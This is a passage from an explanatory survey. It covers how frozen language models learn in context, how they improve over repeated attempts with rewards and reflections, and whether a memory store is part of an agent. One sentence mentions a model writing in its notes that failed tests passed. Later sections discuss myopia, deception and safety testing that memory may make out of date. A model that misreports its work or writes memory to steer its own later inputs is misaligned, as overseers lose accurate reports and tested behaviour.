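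Consistent with these findings, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorized training text but does not amount to running an independent algorithm on symbols.

### A large test with a strict definition

The most direct attempt to settle the question is by de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*. It starts from "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard definition in the theory of machine learning. A learner must, with high probability, keep its error low:

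Pr[error ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. De Wynter requires this to hold even when new cases come from a different distribution than the examples, for instance when the mazes are a different size. This is stricter than the usual definition, in which examples and new cases come from the same distribution. Nothing in the definition requires weights to change, so de Wynter concludes that in-context learning counts as learning mathematically. How well it works is then a matter for experiment.

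The experiment used four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) and nine tasks made mostly of symbols, so that knowledge of ordinary language would help little. The prompts contained 0 to 100 examples, in several styles. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter also mislabeled 5 percent of the data to guard against memorized answers, so even a perfect learner would score only about 95 percent.

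These are some of the best average scores across the four models:

| Task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Finding a fixed pattern in a string of letters | 94 |
| Deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80 |
| Checking whether moves lead through a maze | 63 |
| Checking whether one string is another reversed | 61 |
| Calculating the final balance of a vending machine | 16 |

Accuracy improved with more examples, and differences between models and prompt styles shrank. With enough examples, prompts whose instructions were random words did about as well as ordinary ones, which suggests that the models were inferring the task from the examples. But accuracy fell as new cases became less like the examples, and it fell more than three times as steeply when the prompt told the model to reason step by step as when it gave only examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is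 real but not robust, because models rely too heavily on incidental patterns in the examples.

Some of the low scores may come from mistakes in applying a rule rather than from poor learning, since many prompts explained the task in words. Such mistakes probably explain the low scores on the vending machine task, which requires arithmetic. Simple conventional methods beat the models' average on some tasks (on reversed strings, they scored 72 percent against 61), but they had 2,000 training examples, while a prompt held at most 100.

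The models tested are also old, and de Wynter excluded those trained to reason at length before answering. De Wynter expects such models to do better but still struggle with complex tasks and unfamiliar cases. The study is more useful as evidence that in-context learning can fail on cases unlike the examples than as a guide to what current models can learn.

### Long contexts and weights that change during use

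Min and colleagues found little benefit from more than about eight examples, but in de Wynter's experiment average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100. A 200,000-token context can hold a thousand 200-token examples, which would make a small training set. A developer could put these examples in the prompt or train the weights on them, and the model's behavior would depend on the same data either way. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a general shift toward language models doing more of their learning while in use. The context can include records of earlier attempts and their rewards as well as solved examples.

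A larger context can also bring more interference. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on two kinds of mathematical function, linear and quadratic. They then gave the models linear examples followed by quadratic ones and asked for a quadratic prediction. Predictions were worse when more linear examples came first. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the last.

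In an experiment by Coleman and colleagues, the chat model Vicuna-13B could answer every question about a set of short stories when it saw one story at a time. With eight stories in the context, its accuracy fell to around 75 percent. Summarizing the earlier stories did not help, but removing old ones did. A memory store full of outdated notes could cause a similar problem, even if each note was correct when the model wrote it.

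Other designs let some of the weights change during use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and in-context learning are the same kind of process running at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, the attention layers respond to every new token, while the weights of the networks between them never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues describe these as update frequencies of infinity and zero. They view the original training as a kind of in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context and the weights as a compressed record of it.

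They propose filling the gap with parts that update at intermediate rates. Parts that update faster would adapt more quickly but hold information for less time. They built a model called Hope along these lines and report promising results on tasks that include learning a new language and answering questions about new texts.

In test-time training, a related approach, a program trains some of a model's weights on the material at hand while the model is in use. For example, it might adjust them so that the model gets better at predicting each part of a long document from the parts before it. Those weights then hold information that the model would otherwise have to look up in its context. The model is therefore no longer frozen, and its inner loop includes ordinary training.

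Changing a model's weights does not guarantee that learning lasts, because how long a change lasts depends on what the system keeps and uses again. If the system restores the original weights after each session, the effect of test-time training disappears along with the context. A notes file, however, can affect behavior for months without any change to the weights.

### What remains after a session

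When Monday's session ends, the coding assistant loses everything it learned except what is saved in the store. The note contains a sentence, not the adaptation itself. On Tuesday the model adapts to that sentence by in-context learning, as it would if the developer had written it.

A model with fixed weights will not become more skilled next week from practice today unless a developer trains it on the records. What it learns on Monday can affect Tuesday's session only through a saved record that it reads on Tuesday, such as a note or a comment in the project's code. If the developer deletes the notes file on Tuesday night and no other record mentions the server, the assistant will run into the same connection errors on Wednesday and have to find their cause again.

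## How frozen models improve over repeated attempts

Suppose the coding assistant fails to fix a bug and the developer lets it try again from the original code. The second attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first if the assistant starts with a fresh context, but it may go better if the context includes the first attempt and its test results. Over dozens of attempts, a model with fixed weights can improve a great deal this way. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning when the improvement comes from keeping earlier attempts and their rewards, such as test results, in the context. They disagree about how much the rewards contribute.

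### The loop in symbols

The model attempts a task, and an evaluator (a program, a person or another call to a language model) gives the attempt a reward or a comment. The harness stores a record of the attempt, resets the task, and builds a new context from the task description and the stored records. Then the model tries again.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the context for attempt t as

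C(t) = (φ(τ(1), r(1)), φ(τ(2), r(2)), …, φ(τ(t−1), r(t−1)))

where τ(i) is the transcript of attempt i, r(i) is its reward, and φ is a rendering function that turns the two into text. The model draws its next output from the distribution π(· | q, C(t)), where q is the task description. Only C(t) changes from one attempt to the next.

The function φ determines how the harness presents past attempts to the model. The simplest φ copies the transcript and writes the reward underneath, which Kwon and colleagues call direct in-context reinforcement learning. Another φ has a language model explain what went wrong and keeps only that explanation, called a reflection. The rest of the loop can be the same for both.

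In practice a reflection may also depend on earlier reflections, because the model that writes it can read them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MDForge*, allow for this with a more general rule:

C(t+1) = Update(C(t), a(t), o(t), r(t))

where a(t) is the attempt and o(t) is what the agent observed. This is the update rule for a memory store with the reward written out separately. In most of the experiments below, code builds a new prompt for every attempt. Each attempt is then a session of its own, and the list of records is a small memory store.

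### Reflexion

The practice of writing reflections between attempts comes largely from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Its system has an Actor that attempts the task, an Evaluator that scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model that reads the transcript, the score and the existing memory, then writes a short reflection. The memory usually holds only the last one to three reflections because models at the time had short contexts.

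In one example, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a simulated house. On its first attempt, it took a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, still took the mug first, and switched on the lamp. The order didn't matter, but knowing the location helped because the reset had put everything back in the same place.

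An agent that used reflections solved 130 of 134 household tasks within 12 attempts, while one that retried without them stopped improving after about six. On 100 questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39 to 51 percent. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it rose from 80 to 91 percent.

Reflexion's results depended heavily on the evaluator. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and submitted its program once the tests passed. On HumanEval, 1.4 percent of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3 percent were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1 percent, compared with 80.1 percent for a single attempt. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60 percent in one attempt and the same share with tests but no reflections. It solved 52 percent with reflections but no tests,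 and 68 percent with both.

A weaker model, StarChat-beta, gained nothing from the method. The agent also didn't improve at finding products in a simulated online shop, and Shinn and colleagues stopped that test after four attempts because the reflections weren't helpful.

Later comparisons also found that the benefit depends on what the reflection contains. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) tested Reflexion with GPT-4o. Reflexion's comments were too generic to help an agent find objects in a grid of rooms, but it was the most accurate method when the agent had to gather information from simulated colleagues.

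Wang and colleagues had agents design computer simulations of how strongly molecules bind to each other. Agents with no memory between attempts produced a working program at most twice in five tries, while agents with Reflexion-style summaries did so every time. Detailed critiques based on measurements from each stage of the simulation worked even better on two of the three test systems. On one of them, the rank correlation between predicted and measured binding strength rose from 0.24 to 0.56 for molecules the agent had not seen.

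### Flipped, random and missing rewards

If a reward written in the context works as a reward does in training, false rewards should spoil the improvement or even reverse it.

Kwon and colleagues tested this with Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short Python problems, and ScienceWorld is a text-based world where an agent carries out school science experiments. The model made 50 attempts at each Python problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. They showed it true rewards, flipped rewards (so that the best attempt had the worst score), random rewards, or no rewards.

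With true rewards, the model did clearly better than when it tried repeatedly without memory. With random rewards or none, it improved almost as much. Flipped rewards slightly lowered its scores on the Python problems, but the scores stayed well above those it got without memory.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of rewards. On HumanEval+, for example, final scores were 3.7 points higher with true rewards than with none, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −5.6 to 13.0 points. Kwon and colleagues treat the conditions as indistinguishable but do not claim to have proved that the effect is zero.

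When attempts accumulate, the different versions also end up with different attempts in memory, so in a second experiment the researchers gave six models the same five attempts at each Python problem and changed only the rewards. They called a problem-model pair reward-sensitive if true rewards beat random rewards, flipped rewards and no memory. Of the 360 pairs, 14 were reward-sensitive. Another 133 improved with memory but did no better with true rewards than with false ones, and 213 did not improve.

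The figure of 14 in 360 makes the case that rewards matter little look stronger than it is. Only 147 pairs improved, so 14 is nearly 10 percent of the cases where rewards could have helped. Even if rewards made no difference, true rewards would beat both false versions by luck in about a third of cases, unless scores tied. The much lower count suggests that many scores tied, perhaps because the model already solved the problem every time. Such a problem can't show whether rewards have an effect. When attempts accumulated, about half the improvement on MBPP+ counted as reward-sensitive.

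### Repeating what the context shows

Another experiment gives better evidence of how the model uses its memory. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a Python problem in Qwen-3.5-9B's context, had it write 500 programs, and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten attempts.

| What the context held besides the problem | Programs matching a remembered attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.3 |
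| Ten attempts without rewards | 34.3 |
| Ten attempts with true rewards | 30.5 |
| Ten attempts, all marked as failures | about 27 |
| Ten attempts and an instruction to try something different | about 30 |
| A reflection instead of the attempts | about 12 |

Showing the model its earlier attempts doubled the rate at which it repeated them. Marking the attempts as failures or asking for something different did little to reduce that rate. When the model saw a reflection instead of the attempts, it repeated them less often than it did without memory.

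To measure the effect of a single attempt, the researchers compared how likely the model was to reproduce it with and without that attempt in the context:

Δ = log π(τ | q, C) − log π(τ | q, C without τ)

Δ is an average over the tokens of the attempt. For the worst of the ten attempts, it was 0.416 without rewards, 0.360 with the true low reward, and 0.474 with a false high one. Both rewards shifted Δ in the expected direction, but by at most 0.058, about 14 percent of the effect of showing the attempt without rewards. The gap between the true and false rewards was 0.114, or 27 percent of that effect. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list mattered far more, raising the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0 to 13.2 percent.

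A result in the paper's appendix, however, suggests that a model may make more use of rewards when it has room to reason about them. When the model wrote a short thought before its program, it repeated the best attempt 5.7 percent of the time and the worst 1.3 percent. Without the thought, the rates were 3.0 and 2.5 percent. In the ScienceWorld experiments, the model had almost no room to reason because the instructions called for a single action with no explanation.

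Kwon and colleagues also damaged the attempts in memory. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.245 with intact attempts, 0.243 with their lines shuffled, 0.251 with lines from two programs mixed together, and 0.242 with a stray token that stopped the program from running. The score fell to 0.122 when the attempts were at a different problem. They conclude that the model relies on the general form of relevant attempts, not their correctness. This fits the finding that random labels often do little harm in ordinary in-context learning.

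The ScienceWorld results support only part of that conclusion. Shuffled attempts again did as well as intact ones, but so did attempts at a different task (−43.0 against −42.2, on a scale where serious mistakes lower the score). The comparison includes no score for the model without memory, so it does not show how much the intact attempts helped.

### Evidence that rewards matter

Other experiments found that the rewards were essential. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave models messages from bank customers one at a time, each belonging to one of 77 categories. The model never saw the list of categories. It guessed each message's category and was told whether it was right, and some of its past guesses were included in the context for the next message. Over 10,000 messages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2 to 72.2 percent.

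Llama 3.1 8B started at 17.2 percent on the same task. Its final accuracy depended heavily on what the researchers kept:

| What the context drew on | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct guesses only | 66.0 |
| All guesses with true feedback | 45.8 |
| All guesses without feedback | 30.8 |
| All guesses with inverted feedback | 28.2 |
| Wrong guesses only | 21.4 |

Monea and colleagues call the gains without feedback negligible, although accuracy rose by more than 13 points. But when they replaced the category names with meaningless labels, the models did not improve without feedback.

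The feedback helped most when code used it to discard wrong guesses. This left a list of correct examples for the model to learn from, as in ordinary in-context learning, except that the model had to find the correct answers itself. In a simpler version that did not select past guesses at random, Llama ended at 18.4 percent when the context held all its guesses and 64.8 percent when it held only the correct ones. These results are compatible with those of Kwon and colleagues, because a reward can matter a great deal when it determines what enters the context, even if the model makes poor use of the reward as text.

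The tasks differ too. A model can often judge whether a short Python program looks right, so a score adds little information. But it can infer a bank's categories only from feedback. Kwon and colleagues used numerical rewards in their main experiments, while Monea and colleagues told the model in words whether it was right. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the words did more harm than flipping the numbers had.

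*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that real reinforcement learning can happen in the context. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. The prompt included all of GPT-4.1's earlier attempts at a puzzle, with a score from 0 to 3 for each step. GPT-4.1 solved 90 percent of 100 puzzles at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 49 percent for independent attempts and 44 percent for Reflexion. GPT-4.1 also generated the scores, under a different prompt, so they added no outside information.

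The prompt alternately asked the model for an answer unlike any earlier one and for its best answer, so part of the gain could come from trying more varied answers. But when Song and colleagues always asked for something new and showed no rewards, the model did significantly worse. They also had a model reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training ended, with only a score for each attempt as feedback. The model kept improving over 200 attempts, while Reflexion and independent attempts soon leveled off. Imitation alone can't easily explain this result, because the model could not have known the abstracts beforehand.

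Trying something new also bears on time horizons, because an attempt may score poorly now but provide information for later ones. Such an attempt serves the future whether or not the model cares about it. In this experiment, the prompt asked the model to try something new. In another version, the model chose for itself whether to do so, and it solved 84 percent of the puzzles. The prompt still described both options, so the result does not show that the model would give up a good score now to help later attempts without being told that it could.

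Song and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-32B during a writing task. Of 2,048 attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier text to use), 29 percent gave more or less attention to an attempt depending on its reward, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. The model evidently registers rewards, as Kwon and colleagues also found, but the attention measurements don't show how much the rewards change its answers.

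On present evidence, the gains from repeated attempts are real, but only some of them are well described as "reinforcement learning". The reward-flipping experiments tested models with 4 to 9 billion weights and some mid-range commercial ones, using raw transcripts and fairly short tasks. Larger models follow reversed labels more readily in ordinary in-context learning, so rewards may also affect them more. The same may be true of models trained to use earlier attempts.

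### When a kept failure comes back

If models tend to repeat what they see, a memory full of failures could cause more of them. For example, if the coding assistant's harness stores the complete transcript of a failed fix, the next attempt may contain much the same fix, even if the transcript is marked "failed".

*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot-control agent that keeps coordinates from earlier runs in its memory. In 41 of its 93 failures, at least a quarter of the points it moved to were within a centimeter of a stored coordinate. But copying was not always the mistake. On a nut-tightening task, the agent stayed close to stored coordinates in all 6 of its failures and all 14 of its successes.

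Errors can also spread to new tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that a driving agent did worse when it stored its own imperfect runs than when the researchers replaced them with correct ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a further step, in which a false rule in memory shapes the agent's next attempts and the agent then draws the same rule from them. Those attempts look like new evidence for the rule, even though the rule itself produced them.

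Deleting every record of failure also has a drawback. *AMBER* (2026) compares two trained web agents, one that only adds to its memory and one that rewrites its memory at each step. Five steps after the website returned an error message, fewer than 1 percent of the rewriting agent's runs still had it in memory. After the website first rejected an action, this agent repeated it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agent that kept the messages. An error message identifies what was wrong with a particular action, which makes it more useful than a low score at the end of a long transcript.

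An agent that avoids an old mistake may still not find the right alternative. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) examined 400 failed attempts by GPT-5.4-mini at simulated household tasks. In the tasks that tested learning from a failed action, most errors came from reasoning poorly about the history rather than from ignoring it.

One remedy is to turn a failure into an example to copy. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues built a system that looks through a failed attempt for other goals the agent could have reached, then writes directions for reaching them. In one case, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star, so the system stored a route to the star. When the researchers gave an agent 40 such sets of directions, it reached the goal 34 times.

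## Whether the memory store is part of the agent or of its environment

Suppose a coding assistant with frozen weights does better on Tuesday because of a note it wrote on Monday. Whether it remembered something or looked something up depends on what counts as part of the agent. If the agent is the model's weights alone, the notes file belongs to its environment, and writing the note was an action on the world, like editing the project's code. If the agent is the weights and the memory store together, writing the note changed the agent's internal state. Engineers usually describe recurrent networks in this second way, treating the list of numbers that the network updates at every step and uses to compute its next output as part of the network's state.

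The question is older than language models. Reinforcement learning researchers put memory outside the learner in the 1990s, and philosophers have debated since 1998 whether a notebook can be part of a mind.

### A cart with one bit of memory

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions, and a memoryless policy uses only the agent's current observation. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) gave memoryless learners a few external bits. The learner's observation included the bits, and its actions included setting and clearing them. The paper compares this to tying a string around a finger, or leaving a book by the door so as not to forget it.

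One of their tasks involves a cart on a track. The smallest version has three positions: unloading on the left, a middle, and loading on the right. The cart starts empty on the left, has to fetch a load from the right, and gets a reward when it brings the load back. Its observations include its position but not whether it is loaded.

The middle therefore looks the same on the way out and on the way back. A memoryless cart that always goes right from the middle will pick up the load, come back to the middle, and go right again forever. If it always goes left, it never reaches the load. It could also choose at random, going right with probability p. It then needs 1/p tries on average to get from the middle to the load and 1/(1 − p) tries to get home, and each try costs two moves, so the average trip takes

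2/p + 2/(1 − p)

moves. The smallest possible value is 8, at p = 1/2, while the direct trip takes 4. With one bit, the cart can follow these rules:

| Where the cart is | Bit | Move | New value of the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading place | Either | Right | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | Right | 1 |
| Loading place | Either | Left | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | Left | 0 |

Now every trip takes four moves. The policy is still memoryless because each choice depends only on the current observation, but that observation includes a bit the cart wrote earlier.

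Peshkin and colleagues had learners discover rules for using a one-bit memory by trial and error on a track with five places, where changing the bit took a separate step. Most training runs settled on the shortest trip. Setting the bit earns no immediate reward, and the learning algorithms worked best when tuned to adjust each action according to the reward at the end of the trip.

Agents do not always learn to use a one-bit memory. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) used a game in which an agent must reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls it down, unless it first presses a button that turns the force off. One bit is enough to record whether the force is on, yet neither of two standard learning algorithms could use it to solve the game consistently. Part of the trouble is that the agent can write either value at any time. If it records "off" before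 pressing the button, its next observation looks like one from which the cookie is easy to reach, which makes learning unstable.

The agents did better with a memory in which they could only choose whether to save their current observation. Notes and transcripts differ in a similar way. A model can write in a note that the tests passed when they failed, but a saved transcript would also contain the test results.

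### Two descriptions of the same loop

Let o be what the world shows the agent at some step and m the contents of the memory. The policy π picks an action a and a memory write w, and a rule Γ then updates the memory:

(a, w) = π(o, m)

m′ = Γ(m, w, o, a, r, o′)

where r is the reward and o′ the next observation. If the agent is π alone, it observes both o and m, and both a and w are actions. If the agent also includes m and Γ, it observes only o, its only action is a, and m is its internal state. The equations are the same either way. Peshkin and colleagues use both descriptions at once: their agent has two components, a set of memory bits and a learner. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the learner makes the whole agent behave optimally.

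Training can treat internal and external memory differently. With a recurrent network, the training program works backwards through the history to calculate how earlier internal states should have been different. With external bits, the learner tries out writes and finds out from the reward whether they helped. Engineers often decide whether memory belongs to the agent or the environment by which of these methods trains it. This test can't classify a frozen assistant's notes file, because the file gets neither kind of training while the assistant is in use.

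### Memory that nobody set out to write

A memory doesn't need a special write action. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) had simple learners search for a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. A learner with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward when the shortest path was visible than a learner with 64 did when it wasn't. The researchers say an agent externalizes memory when it would need more internal capacity to do as well without traces like this path.

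In another experiment, the learner's own movements left a trail that slowly faded. The trail helped the learner, although it got no reward for leaving or following it. This evidence is weaker, because the trail clearly made up for a smaller capacity at only one of the sizes tested. The linear learners with fewer weights also saw a smaller patch of the grid, so the differences in capacity were partly differences in how much of the grid the learners could see.

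Still, the experiment shows why it is hard to count the notes file as part of the agent without also counting other parts of the developer's project. The coding assistant's past output also reaches it through code comments, the function names it chose, and the bug fix itself. If everything that carries an agent's past output into its future input is part of the agent, then so is much of the project. A narrower boundary needs a further condition.

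### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed such conditions for people. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, because the notebook does for him what biological memory does for her.

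Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook explains the difference. Two coding assistants with identical weights and different notes files are in much the same position.

Four features of Otto's case make the notebook count, in their view:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
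- Its information is available to him without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads in it.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last feature is necessary, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They think the word "belief" applies less well as more of the features are missing, with no sharp cutoff.

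Clark and Chalmers also borrow David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's idea of an epistemic action, which changes the world in order to make a mental task easier. For example, players of the video game Tetris can physically rotate a falling block in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, whereas rotating it in their heads takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a block fits. A memory write is also an epistemic action, so it could count as both an action and part of the agent's thinking.

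Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to something with having it as a part. A nerve that makes a muscle contract is closely connected to the muscle but isn't part of it. Similarly, Otto's notebook may not be part of his memory even if he always carries it, uses it constantly and trusts it completely. Showing that it is would require a theory of what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa suggest that cognition involves certain kinds of causal process, as well as representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The notebook fails the second condition because written words get their meaning by convention.

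In a reply printed with their chapter, Clark accepts that coupling does not make a notebook cognitive in itself, but points out that a single brain cell does not think either. He asks when an object belongs to a larger cognitive system and when the system merely uses it, and the conditions about access and trust are meant to answer that. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) also defends the extended mind against the objection.

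Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone proves little. But their own test, which requires meaning that doesn't depend on convention, is hard to apply to an AI system. A notes file in English fails because its words get their meaning from convention. Whether anything inside a language model has meaning of its own is disputed, and if nothing does, the weights fail too. The test would then exclude both the file and the weights from cognition without showing whether they form one agent. Their case against extended minds also rests on evidence about how human brains differ from tools, and that evidence doesn't carry over to models.

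### A file that others can edit and read

A notes file like the one in Claude Code meets the condition of constant use better than Otto's notebook does, because the harness loads it at the start of every session whether or not the model would have looked. Once loaded, the text is in the context, so the model can use it without effort. A searchable database meets both conditions less well because most of it is absent from any given session. An agent that uses ReasoningBank also has to discuss whether each lesson applies, so it treats the lessons as a person treats a colleague's advice, not as Otto treats his notebook.

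The question is harder when someone else edits the memory. Suppose that on Monday a developer changes the assistant's note to call for a shared test server instead of a local one. On Tuesday the model reads the new line just as it would have read the old one. The line is always there, easy to use and probably trusted, but no earlier session of the assistant ever accepted it. Whether a model can accept anything "consciously" is a separate question. If past acceptance matters, the developer's line is an instruction from outside; otherwise, the developer has changed what the assistant believes. Clark and Chalmers raise the case of a tampered notebook but leave it open.

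Suppose also that a second model, which reviews code, loads the same file. The file could then meet the conditions for both models and be part of two agents at once. Clark and Chalmers accept a similar case among people, in which a waiter at someone's favorite restaurant might store that person's beliefs about what they like to eat. So sharing a memory store creates no contradiction, but one could no longer count agents by counting memory stores.

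By these conditions, a short file that the harness always loads and the model relies on by default qualifies as part of the agent about as well as Otto's notebook does. A large shared database whose contents the model evaluates before using them qualifies much less well.

### Looking for agents by experiment

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, try to find agents by causal experiment. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability

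0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to find this out, it will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe will not adjust if someone widens the pipe, so it isn't an agent.

By this test, a thermostat is not an agent either. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep working as before, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies learned by reinforcement learning also fail the test, because they do not adapt once frozen. On their account, the agent is the policy together with the training process that produced it.

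A language model complicates this verdict because it can adapt within a session to what it reads. But the weights can't adapt from one session to the next without the memory store. Suppose the project's tests permanently switch from needing a database server to needing a mail server. Without a store, the assistant has to rediscover this every day, whereas with one it can correct its note after the first bad session and begin the next by starting the mail server.

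The same kind of experiment can test why an assistant writes to memory. Suppose the harness stops loading the notes file, and the assistant has a chance to learn this. If it keeps writing notes as before, it probably doesn't write them to help later sessions.

But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeler includes, so the method can't draw the boundary by itself. Their example is a system in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, although the two parts together are. The same mistake is possible with an assistant that has a separate memory manager. Even if the model that does the tasks writes nothing for later sessions and the manager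 does no tasks, the two together can steer what happens later.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in the mouse example only if the model includes extra variables for the rules behind each event, even though adding them leaves the model essentially the same. The paper proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is on a continuous scale instead.

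Some AI safety researchers settle the matter by definition. They call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates while in use, and they count changes to its memory banks, its tools and the code around the model as well as to its weights. The coding assistant is then a continual learner as soon as it saves a note. They even count an agent that rewrites confusing code to avoid misreading it again, which puts part of the user's project inside the agent. They use this broad definition because developers do most of their safety testing before release, and any lasting change after that can make the results out of date.

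### What changes with the boundary

Saving a note can be described as planning or as ordinary remembering, depending on whether the memory store counts as part of the agent. Suppose an assistant spends the last minute of a session writing a note for a later session. If the agent is only the weights, writing the note is an action that takes time now and helps later, and choosing it for that later benefit would be non-myopic. If the store is part of the agent, saving the note is just remembering, which we don't normally call far-sighted in people.

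The meaning of "same agent" also depends on whether the agent includes the store. If the agent is only the weights, one agent serves every customer, and neither Monday's note nor the developer's edit changed it. If the agent includes the store, each customer with a separate store has a different agent, and the note and the edit both changed the agent whose store they altered.

The effect of the note on Tuesday's reward stays the same. It is

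E[r | do(write the note)] − E[r | do(write nothing)]

where r is Tuesday's reward, E means the average, and "do" means that an experimenter makes the write happen or prevents it. If Tuesday's fix succeeds 80 percent of the time with the note and 60 percent without it, and a success earns a reward of 1, the effect is 0.2 on either account of what the agent is. Whether training credits the note with that 0.2 depends on whether its episode includes Tuesday, and moving the boundary does not change that either.

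Counting the memory store as part of the agent does not show that the system is non-myopic by construction. A recurrent network's state is part of the network, yet training may or may not credit an early state for later results. If the training program stops backpropagating after one time step, the network still carries information forward, but training no longer rewards it for carrying information that helps later.

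### Testing, copying and resetting

The boundary matters when developers decide what to test, copy or erase. If they test the model with an empty store, they learn only about the weights. After six months of use, a customer's assistant has the same weights plus six months of notes, and it may behave differently. Testing every customer's store would be expensive, and a realistic artificial store is hard to make because real ones reflect months of work.

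A model's weights and its notes can be copied separately. A new customer gets the weights without anyone's notes. An existing customer who upgrades to a new model may keep the old notes, and would probably still call the result the same assistant. This matters if the old model had a fault, because the new one may read notes the old one wrote.

A reset can also miss part of the system. Closing a session clears the context but not the memory store, and restoring earlier weights doesn't remove notes written since. Deleting the notes file removes those notes, but a transcript, a shared database or a comment in the code may still carry the same information into a later session.

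## When a path to future inputs becomes an incentive to use it

The note about the database server changes what the coding assistant reads on Tuesday, whether or not anything rewards the assistant for writing it. Having such a memory therefore doesn't rule out the assistant being myopic.

The strongest version of the argument is that a system with a memory store can't avoid shaping its own later inputs. Whether or not a session writes a note, it settles part of what the next session has to work with. No training method can change this, because it follows from how the store works. On this view, the system is therefore non-myopic by construction.

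Surveys of agent memory come close to this argument without drawing its conclusion. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory, which then shapes its later decisions. Ding and colleagues call an agent that resets after each task stateless "by construction", and argue that a lasting store makes its past relevant again. Both points concern influence on the future, but the worry about deception is more specifically that an agent might act for the sake of that influence.

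An agent can affect the future and still be myopic. In the standard example, a myopic agent presses the button with the delayed penalty, which has a large effect on the next episode. The agent counts as myopic because it gives that effect no weight.

### A diagram of the decision

A causal influence diagram shows a decision and its effects. In *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021), decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximize, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent can observe what the arrow comes from before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

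For the assistant's note, the main chain is

write → store → next context → next action → next reward

There is also an arrow from the write to Monday's reward, because writing takes time that the assistant could spend on Monday's bug.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, draw nearly the same chain for memory systems in general, from an operation on the store to the store's contents, to the retrieved passages, to the next output. But their diagram shows only causes and effects. An influence diagram also shows which outcomes the agent is trying to improve, and the case for calling a memory system non-myopic depends on that information.

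### Instrumental control incentives

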